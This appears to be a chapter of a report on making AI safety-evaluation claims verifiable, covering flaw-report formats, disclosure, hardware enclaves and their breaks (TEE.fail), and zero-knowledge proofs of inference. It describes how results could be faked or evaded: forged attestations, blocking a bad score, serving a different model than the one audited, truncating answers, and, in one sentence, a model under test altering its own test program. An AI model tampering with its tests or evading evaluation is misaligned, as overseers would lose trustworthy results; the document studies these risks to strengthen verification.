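A finding describes one failure: the flaw, the evidence for it, its severity, the versions it affects and whether anyone has fixed it. A customer can't get this detail from a score such as "12 of 500", which could mean, for example, that Model M explained how to pick a lock 12 times or that it gave 12 sets of instructions for a weapon. An invented finding about Model M could read: "The model gives usable instructions in answer to request 17 when the user writes in Portuguese. We saw this in 3 of 100 attempts on 9 March 2026. Severity: high. Status: not fixed."

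Engineers already exchange findings about ordinary software in standard formats. SARIF is for tools that detect faults, OSCAL's assessment-results model is for auditors who examine a whole system, and VEX is for suppliers who tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product.

| Part of the finding | SARIF | OSCAL assessment results | VEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Rule identifier and message | Finding, with a description of the weakness | Identifier and description of the flaw |
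| Evidence | Location in the code, attachments | Observations | Optional notes on how the author decided the status |
| Severity | None, note, warning or error | Characteristics of the risk | No field among the minimum elements |
| Affected version | Revision of the code that the tool scanned | System named in the assessment plan | Product identifier |
| Status | New, unchanged, updated or absent since an earlier run | Whether the system meets the requirement | Not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation |

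### SARIF, OSCAL and VEX

SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format) holds the output of tools that examine a program's code without running it. Developers often use several of these tools, and OASIS (2020), the standards body that approved version 2.1.0, noted that their results were hard to combine when each tool had its own format. Under the schema that SchemaStore publishes, each run must name the tool, but a result needs only a message. Fields such as the severity, the location, a proposed fix and the number of times the tool saw the fault are optional. A scan that found nothing must still include an empty list of results, so that a reader can tell a clean scan from a missing one.

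To track a fault over time, software has to recognise it when it reappears. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* describes how GitHub does this with a fingerprint, a value that identifies the affected line of code. The rule identifier and file path also have to stay the same. If the path changes, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one for the same fault. GitHub also uses the tool's version number to judge whether a result changed because of the tool or the code. An AI verifier similarly has to judge whether the harness caused the difference when two evaluation harnesses give different scores.

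OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is a family of formats from NIST. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, the assessment-results model grew out of the reports that auditors write for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. An auditor records observations, which are individual pieces of evidence for or against compliance, and draws findings from them. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "not-satisfied", according to *Assessment Results*, the documentation for Lula, an open-source tool that writes assessment-results files. The file also has a log of the auditor's actions, a list of the requirements the auditor reviewed, and an expiry date for the results. It can also contain "attestations", which here means only assertions by the auditor.

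Every OSCAL results file must refer to an assessment plan, so a program can compare what the auditors planned to check with what they checked. This could expose some omissions. For example, if Lab L had published a plan for five runs of HazardSet, a results file with only one run would look incomplete.

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) complements the software bill of materials. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example finds the flawed compression library in the software of a scanner. The scanner may still be safe if its software never calls the faulty code. The supplier can say so in a VEX statement, which pairs one flaw with one or more products and gives a single status. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) sets rules for each status:

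- **Not affected:** the author must explain why, either in free text or with one of five standard reasons, such as "vulnerable code not in execute path".
- **Affected:** the author must include a statement about what to do, which should describe how to remove or reduce the problem.
- **Fixed:** the listed products contain fixes for the flaw.
- **Under investigation:** nobody has reached a conclusion yet, and the status should change when someone does.

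Someone other than the supplier can also write a VEX statement, and software that implements VEX must support digital signatures. VEX has no default status, so customers cannot assume that a product missing from the document is safe.

Software can process all three formats because their identifiers stay the same across documents and their permitted values come from short, fixed lists. The hospital's software can list every product marked "affected" without interpreting prose.

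### Flaw reports for AI

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, presented the proposals of a 34-author paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems never report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The proposals included a standard AI Flaw Report, legal wording to protect good-faith researchers, rewards for reporting flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to every affected developer.

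In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned much of this into working software. They began by comparing 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and no machine-readable standard for passing reports on.

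Their own form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which fields the reporter sees. There are up to 30, and six are required. Steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measures and an identifier for the session in which it appeared are all optional. The software produces a structured file, which the reporter can download or send to developers, agencies and databases of their choice.

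The published example of such a file still has some of the old problems. It gives the affected version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a general name with no date. According to the description, the reporter also extracted parts of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Neither appears in the field for affected systems, so a program searching that field would miss them. The example gives the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon" and has no status or signature. Longpre and colleagues say that reports can be converted to VEX, but the statuses they list ("exploited", "investigating" and "remediated") do not match VEX's four.

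OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the OECD and several security organisations and databases helped to develop FLARE-AI, and some of them have committed to receiving its reports. The list is promising, but these commitments do not show that the organisations are using the system yet. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring the system's effect on reporting rates to future work.

Other evidence also suggests that adoption is low. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is an open catalogue that gives each flaw an identifier, much as security databases do for ordinary software. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. Only 46 vendors,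 or 17%, clearly explained how to report AI vulnerabilities. The most common approach was to leave the existing security policy unchanged.

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation introduced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). There seem to be no public figures yet on how many organisations use it.

### A flaw that appears in 3% of attempts

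Even if every developer adopted these formats, the finding about request 17 would fit them badly. Suppose Model M's true rate of giving the instructions in Portuguese is 3%, and that attempts are independent. If Lab L's staff try to reproduce the flaw n times, the chance that they see nothing is

- (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

With 20 attempts, the chance of missing the flaw is about 54%, so Lab L could in good faith close the report as "not reproducible" when the tester was right. The staff would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw. "Reproducible" therefore has to mean that a second tester gets a similar rate, and the report has to state the number of attempts. SARIF can record that a tool detected a fault three times, but its result has no dedicated field for the 100 attempts. If the next run produced no harmful answers by chance, SARIF software could label the flaw "absent".

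A session identifier partly avoids this problem because Lab L can use it to find the exact conversation in its logs and confirm that the model gave the answer, without reproducing it. But only Lab L can do this, so an outside verifier would have to trust Lab L's account of its logs.

The affected version is just as hard to identify. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. VEX is more flexible because its product identifier can be a hash, a range of versions or a range of dates. Lab L could list Model M "from 2 March to 31 May 2026", although dates identify a hosted model only if every customer got the same configuration on those days.

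A supplier of ordinary software can often identify the affected versions by checking which ones contain the faulty code. A language model has no faulty line of code to look for, so Lab L would have to test again after each update and decide whether any failure it found was the same flaw. Suppose that after the June update, Model M refuses request 17 in Portuguese but complies 4% of the time in Spanish. If the flaw's identifier covers only Portuguese, Lab L can mark it "fixed" even though users can get the same instructions in Spanish. But Lab L may never be able to mark the flaw "fixed" if the identifier covers every language.

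A fingerprint of the prompt would change with a single word, so it would miss duplicate reports whose prompts differ slightly. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that such reports could flood the system. They suggested matching reports by meaning instead. That would reduce duplicates, but two databases using different matching software might then list different numbers of flaws for the same model.

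"Fixed" is the hardest of the three terms to apply. If Lab L updates the model and then gets no harmful answers in n attempts, the highest true rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

- 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 attempts, this is about 3%, so a perfect result could still mean that the update had changed nothing. For 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.3%. At that rate, 10,000 such requests would still produce about 30 harmful answers.

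VEX has no status for a flaw that has become rarer but still occurs. A supplier can declare a product "not affected" because of built-in protections, but CISA specifies that these must "completely prevent exploitation based on known attack vectors". A content filter that stops 99% of attempts would not qualify. An honest supplier might therefore have to mark every version of a model "affected", and customers could not use the status to choose between versions. Lab L could write "0 of 1,000 attempts on 4 June" in the optional status notes, but a program could not reliably compare that text with another supplier's.

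OSCAL handles this case better than VEX or SARIF. An auditor could turn the question into a requirement, such as "Model M complies with request 17 in fewer than 1% of attempts in each of ten languages". The observations would hold the counts, the finding would record whether the model met the requirement, and the expiry date would show when to test again. Readers could still dispute the 1% threshold, but they could see it. But this requires an auditor with a plan, a budget for thousands of attempts and permission to make them. FLARE-AI's short form better suits a researcher who has come across one alarming answer, provided they fill in the optional fields.

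### How much detail to share

The steps to reproduce a flaw are the most useful part of a finding, both to a verifier and to someone who wants to exploit the flaw. The case for sharing them widely is strongest when a flaw affects many models. If the Portuguese version of request 17 also works on three competitors' models, a report sent only to Lab L leaves the competitors' users exposed. Longpre and colleagues also cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up companies' fixes for ordinary software.

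A central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports, and reporters choose who receives them. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. It also blocks reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. These precautions are sensible, but they move some of the risk to the recipients. A reporter who sends full details to a dozen developers creates a dozen copies, and the details are only as safe as the copy held by the company with the weakest security.

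In ordinary security, researchers usually warn the supplier privately and give it time to fix a flaw before they publish. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, does this for only some AI flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible problems that people widely agree are undesirable, that malicious actors could soon use to cause concrete harm, and that have a specific, feasible fix. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws, a separate category that includes patterns that make a model less trustworthy or harm its users' wellbeing.

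The distinction makes sense because a delay helps most when the developer can use it to remove the flaw, but the most dangerous AI flaws do not fit the distinction neatly. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks (methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) as security vulnerabilities. A developer may only be able to make such a jailbreak work less often, so waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing. If Transluce published only the rate and severity, customers would learn that the flaw existed but could not test whether Lab L's next update had reduced it.

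## Hardware reports that a test was run

Lab L could sign a complete result record even if nobody had ever sent the HazardSet requests to Model M. Repeating the test would be a way to check the record, but Lab L keeps its weights secret, and the owner of a test set often wants to hide the questions from developers, who might train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluations have to protect both sides' secrets, and that current methods are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

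An enclave might solve both problems. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions. The test runs where the computer's operator cannot read it, and a chip signs a report of the software the computer loaded.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain why a stranger might believe such a report. The process has six steps:

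1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the test. These hashes are called measurements.
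4. The enclave creates a fresh key pair for receiving data. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements and the new public key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. The verifier also checks that the report includes a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
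6. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts their data so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and sends it in.

The comparison in step 5 is only as reliable as the expected values. A measurement identifies software but doesn't show what the software does, so someone has to read the source code, build it and compute the expected hash. With reproducible builds, any outsider can do this, and a single honest rebuilder who gets a different value can expose a substitution.

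The processor's firmware is closed, so verifiers have to trust the manufacturer for that layer. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because verifiers already trust the same manufacturer to vouch for the key. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot alter it to target one of them.

The software inside the enclave needs restrictions too. If an administrator could log in remotely, they could change the test program after the processor had signed the report. Operating systems for enclaves therefore disable remote login and give programs few or no ways to send data out. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tried to alter its own test program, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the measurements they describe record what the enclave loaded and would not by themselves reveal a later change.

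Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes enclaves for AI systems that help public agencies score grant applications. Bicakci writes that an enclave's report certifies that the right model, with the right scoring rules, processed an unmodified input and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not that the model's decision was good.

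For Lab L, a matching report could rule out a score that an employee had simply typed in. But as with a hosted build service, the report helps only if someone the verifier trusts has read the test program.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for running safety tests this way. It has three protocols, each of which runs in a fresh enclave:

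- Prepare: the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the enclave makes a smaller, quantised copy. The signed report contains the hashes of both, so others can accept the copy as an honest conversion without seeing either.
- AttestableAudit: the developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result. A signed report, which links the result to the hashes of the model and the test, goes into a transparency log.
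- Inference: the enclave downloads the earlier reports and loads the model only if its hash matches theirs. Users send encrypted prompts, and each answer comes with a report that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The Inference protocol addresses the problem of hosted models by having the enclave refuse to load any weights other than the audited ones. The claim would then stay bound to the hosted model for as long as the provider used the system. A user could also give a regulator a signed answer as evidence of a flaw the audit had missed, without needing the provider's logs.

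Users still have to trust the content of the test, because the auditor shares the test program and questions only with the regulator, and everyone else sees a hash. The published pseudocode for AttestableAudit also omits the result from the data that the processor signs, although the text describes the report as covering it. This is probably a mistake, but a system that followed the pseudocode exactly would produce a report that was valid for any score.

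Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, an AWS cloud service. The enclaves ran on ordinary processors with limited memory, so the team used a small open model, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages to a chatbot). They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on two ordinary machines and on a GPU that ran the model at 16-bit precision.

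| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of the prototype at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their own prices do not support this figure:

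- enclave against GPU: 5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48
- ordinary 4-core machine against GPU: 2.61 ÷ 0.12 = 21.75

The published figure therefore appears to compare the GPU with the 4-core machine without an enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost again, because getting the same four cores required a larger machine.

Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. If Model M's answers to HazardSet averaged 200 tokens, 500 answers would total 100,000 tokens. The prototype would produce them for $5.80 but take about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. Testing an AI agent that generated a million tokens would take more than six days.

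Running in an enclave did not noticeably change the scores. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the three ordinary machines to randomness in how the model picks words. They attribute most of the gap between those machines and the GPU to the quantised model and a shorter input limit.

That gap matters because the Prepare protocol would let a developer test a small copy and then serve the full model to customers. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but the two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. Their toxic answer counts were much closer, at about 12 and 13 out of 500. However, only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in every 500, were jailbreak attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how quantisation affects a model's refusals when users try to get around them.

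Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with built-in enclave support could have an overhead as low as fivefold, but they left it for future work.

### Google's double-blind evaluation

Google has since used a GPU enclave to let outsiders test one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the project in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask and colleagues give the technical details.

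The aim was to keep test questions out of the model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong signs that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to store an evaluator's prompts, but they still receive the prompts in readable form and could accidentally add them to a training set.

Two organisations tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical and biological weapons, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

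OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the evaluators and Google DeepMind. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot, run in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The pilot tested GPT-2, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own model, on a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. It showed which security features were still missing, but because the model and data were public, neither side would have lost anything if the protection had failed.

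Real secrets create a problem that the 2024 pilot could avoid. Two parties can safely share an enclave if both have read all the code that will run in it. But the code that runs a commercial model is a trade secret, and so is some evaluators' test code. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party hide the sensitive parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both parties have approved the code. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

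Google did not fully follow this design. Its software for running Gemini contained proprietary components, and the team decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. As a result, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, and the approved-list check did not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can independently reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because the builds require private signing keys. Google does publish the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. They acknowledge, too, that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

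These limits undermine the main argument for enclaves. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. But here the cloud provider was also the developer under test, and it had put unexamined code inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues also warn that unknown code in an enclave could copy a user's data and send it out.

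AVERI therefore still had to rely partly on Google's good faith, and Isaac and colleagues overstate when they write that the system can "cryptographically verify" that both sides' data stays private. But the arrangement was safer for AVERI than an ordinary hosted test. To read AVERI's prompts, Google would have had to build a leak deliberately, whereas its normal service would have received them all in readable form.

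Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the project has not yet produced an evaluation claim that a third party could check. If it did, the hardware report would cover only part of the claim, because AVERI's staff judged the model's answers and a reader would have to trust AVERI for the final score. Trask and colleagues also describe no equivalent of the Inference protocol. A customer would need one to confirm that the public version of Gemini had the same weights as the version tested.

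The project suggests that speed is no longer the main obstacle, at least for a model that fits on one GPU. Trask and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA article, put the overhead at less than 5%, and report that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. The team has not yet tried the method on the multi-GPU clusters that larger models need.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

All of these designs assume that the processor's private key never leaves the chip. In autumn 2025, two research projects showed that someone with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract keys that Intel's system relies on to sign reports.

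WireTap, published on 30 September, affected an older type of Intel enclave. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, affected newer Intel and AMD machines, including those using Intel's TDX, which Google used in its Gemini tests. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The keys came from machines with Intel's highest trust rating. An attacker with such a key can sign a report about any software on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest rating. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's checks while running AI software without enclave protection, and they could present an NVIDIA report from a different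 computer as their own.

The researchers told The Hacker News that they could "provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process". Lab L could fake a result of "0 of 500" in the same way, and a verifier who carried out every check in step 5 would accept it.

AMD said it had no plans to address the attack because its enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and Intel took the same position. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The Hacker News reported no response from NVIDIA and no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

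Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers had stated the limit in their documentation before the attacks, so they can't fairly be accused of breaking a promise. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use enclaves so that their users won't have to trust the operator. AI evaluations use enclaves for the same reason, and the documentation does not make the reports any more reliable for this use.

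Software changes can reduce the risk, though the researchers expect them to be expensive. Most later remedies instead try to verify a processor's location. Chuang and colleagues report that operators of enclave networks have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list.

The essay on physical integrity describes two schemes of this kind. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the company that runs a machine signs a statement that it controls the machine's processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so reports forged under the old one no longer match a current endorsement. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the essay appeared. In the other scheme, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a given machine. It is already used on a small scale, but someone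 has to check each processor.

### When the developer holds the machine

Location checks work when the data centre's owner has no reason to cheat. This is the case when a hospital rents an enclave from a large cloud company, which would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's records. The building also has guards and biometric locks, and an attack would need several people to take part or ignore it.

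By contrast, if Lab L ran a safety test in its own data centre, it would benefit from a better score, have as much time as it liked with the machine, and already control the operating system, which Schneier lists as another requirement of the TEE.fail attack. An ownership endorsement would not help, because it would only be Lab L's own statement that it had the machine.

If a company is willing to commit fraud, a hardware report from its own machines is not much stronger evidence than its signature. The report could even do harm if a chip manufacturer's certificate led readers to trust it more.

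The report still has some value in that setting. It would stop an employee without access to the hardware from changing 12 to 10, and it would catch honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of the model. Faking the result would also take planning and specialist work, probably by several people, any of whom might later reveal it.

The essay suggests that a report signed by Google's Confidential Space, the service used in the Gemini test, can also serve as Google's endorsement that the machine is in one of its data centres. This endorsement is useful to an outside company that rents the machine, but it did not help AVERI, because it came from the company whose model AVERI was testing.

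If the machine were moved to the evaluator's premises, the evaluator could use the same kind of attack to steal the weights, a risk that few developers would accept. A cloud company with no stake in the result is a better host, provided that both sides trust its staff. Schnabl and colleagues used AWS, which had not developed the Llama model they tested. They write that the enclave's memory encryption keeps out physical attackers, but according to the essay on physical integrity, Nitro has no memory encryption and offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

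Another option is to run the same test on several manufacturers' hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this so that readers can choose which report to believe, but they warn that it weakens secrecy, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions. It would also add little assurance if Lab L owned all the machines, since the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

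If the machines had different owners, a false score might stand out, but only if it was far from the others. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, three ordinary machines ran the same 4-bit model and got MMLU scores between 48.6% and 52.6%. With that much variation, a developer could understate its failure rate by a point or two without being noticed.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for monitoring AI hardware between parties who do not trust each other. The design starts from physical security, requiring guards, access controls and inspections to confirm that devices are correctly wired and installed, so that signing keys in the hardware are not the only defence against tampering. To apply this to HazardSet, Lab L would have to let outsiders inspect and watch the machines that ran the test. Neither Schnabl and colleagues nor Google's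 partners tried anything so intrusive.

Whoever controls the machine can also suppress a result without forging anything. In the AttestableAudit protocol, the enclave publishes the score itself, so Lab L could not edit it first. But Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that block communication from their threat model, and an operator who saw a score of 23 could cut the connection before the score reached the log, then rerun the test, hoping for 12. The enclave publishes an initial report when it starts, so an attentive reader might notice an audit that began and never finished, though a crash would look the same.

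## Mathematical proofs that a test was run

Hardware reports are weakest when the developer owns the machine, because someone with physical access can steal the signing key. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) avoids this problem because it does not depend on the machine. The proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights.

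Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to be proved as

- y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the weights, x the prompt, r a random seed that the model's owner did not choose, F the model's computation and y the output. In a HazardSet run, x might be request 17 and y Model M's answer. Anyone can check the proof later without having the weights.

### How a proof works

Suppose a model has only two weights, 3 and 2. Given the inputs 4 and 5, it computes 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. Lab L could prove this in four steps:

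1. Lab L publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. Software turns the computation into a list of equations, called a circuit. Here they are a = w₁ × 4, b = w₂ × 5 and a + b = 22.
3. Lab L fills in the secret values (3, 2, 12 and 10) and computes a proof that they satisfy every equation and that the weights match the commitment.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the inputs and the output.

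The commitment is necessary because other weights, such as −2 and 6, would also give 22.

A language model needs billions of such equations, and the verifier avoids checking each one by using polynomials. The prover encodes the values as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so

- chance of missing an error ≤ d ÷ number of possible points

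Solberg's system, Sable, draws most of these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. A hash of the prover's earlier messages determines each point, so the prover cannot choose a convenient one and the verifier does not have to be present.

### South and colleagues' verifiable evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this method to evaluation claims in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The researchers considered two kinds of fraud: publishing a score that no model achieved, and testing one model but serving another. In the second, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a developer could tune a model for safety, report its results, and then serve the untuned model because it performs better.

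Under their design, Lab L would run HazardSet as usual, save each request and answer, and later generate a proof for each pair. Every proof would include the same hash of the weights. Lab L could then publish all 500 proofs with the answers, and anyone could recount the 12. To keep the answers private, it could instead build a further circuit that checks the proofs, applies the scoring rule and reveals only the total. This suits hazardous answers better, but it takes more computation, and someone has to audit the scoring code.

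South and colleagues tested small models. Each proof for a 19,800-parameter image classifier took 3.1 seconds to generate. A proof for nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, covered only one token and took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to generate and 2.7 seconds to check. A proof for an image decoder with four times as many parameters took only 142 seconds to generate, partly because the decoder's circuit had less than a quarter as many equations.

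Their proofs also relied on public parameters whose creation leaves behind secret data that could undermine the system. Many contributors generated the parameters in a ceremony, and the proofs are secure if at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret data. A year later, the software, ezkl, was still in early beta and unsuitable for production, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

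### Proofs for large language models

Proving has since become much faster. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, proving time per token fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 seconds in three years, according to the talk notice *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*. Another system, zkLLM, proved a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B in 388 seconds, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

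The largest language model with a published proof appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves Maverick's output at about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 graphics processor. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, researchers had proved Maverick's output only once before, and needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At about 51 seconds per token, that was more than 5,000 times slower than FlashProve, though the hardware may have differed.

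*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the other main figures. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the work. Sable has proved Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all 32 billion. Proving a 4,096-token sequence took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. The proof was 134.8 MiB and took 19 seconds to check. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

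The two systems also differ in how much of an answer they check. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the one the model rates most likely after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg designed a rival system and so has an interest in the comparison, but FlashProve's code is public, so others can check the description.

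These gaps matter for a safety test. Suppose Model M starts an answer with a warning and then gives the dangerous instructions. If Lab L kept only the warning, the proof could still pass, and the scorer might count the answer as a refusal. Sable's proof would expose the cut because it covers the stopping rule, the random seed and every generated token.

### What 500 answers would cost

The table uses the published figures to estimate the cost of proving 500 answers. The first row assumes 200 tokens per answer and a separate proof for each token. The other rows assume one proof per answer, and the FlashProve row also assumes that FlashProve's looser check takes no longer than its default one. The hardware differs between rows.

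| System | Model | Proving | Total proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' system | nanoGPT (250,000 parameters) | 8.8 years | 70 GB | 3.1 days |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 54 hours | 92 MB | 20 minutes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 78 minutes | 9.4 GB | 2.4 hours |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 12.8 hours | 71 GB | 2.6 hours |

The FlashProve estimate uses the batch timings that Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports, in which 24 requests took about 224 seconds:

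- 500 ÷ 24 ≈ 21 batches
- 21 × 224 seconds ≈ 78 minutes

If a verifier wanted the stricter default check for every token, Lab L would need 100,000 proofs, which would take about 11 days on one H100. At the GPU price Solberg used, Sable's 500 proofs would cost about $32, or about $320 with ten attempts per request.

The computation required is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to proving a test with short questions and answers, at least on models of these sizes. Tests of AI agents are harder to prove because FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and the longest sequence Solberg reports proving had 16,384. An agent that worked through a million tokens would far exceed both.

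### The model that the proof covers

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the original model that uses only integers, because a proof needs a computation that always gives the same result. Commercial services usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the machine handles together.

The integer version sometimes behaves differently from the original model. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. One changed token can alter everything after it, so the integer version might comply with a request that the original refused.

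Lab L would therefore have to run HazardSet on the integer version, and the proved result would apply only to that version. A customer could rely on that result if Lab L also served the integer version. Solberg built software to do this for Qwen2.5-32B. It generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 sequences at once. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Those tests do not measure refusals, so a safety evaluation would still need its own comparison.

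### Checking a random sample

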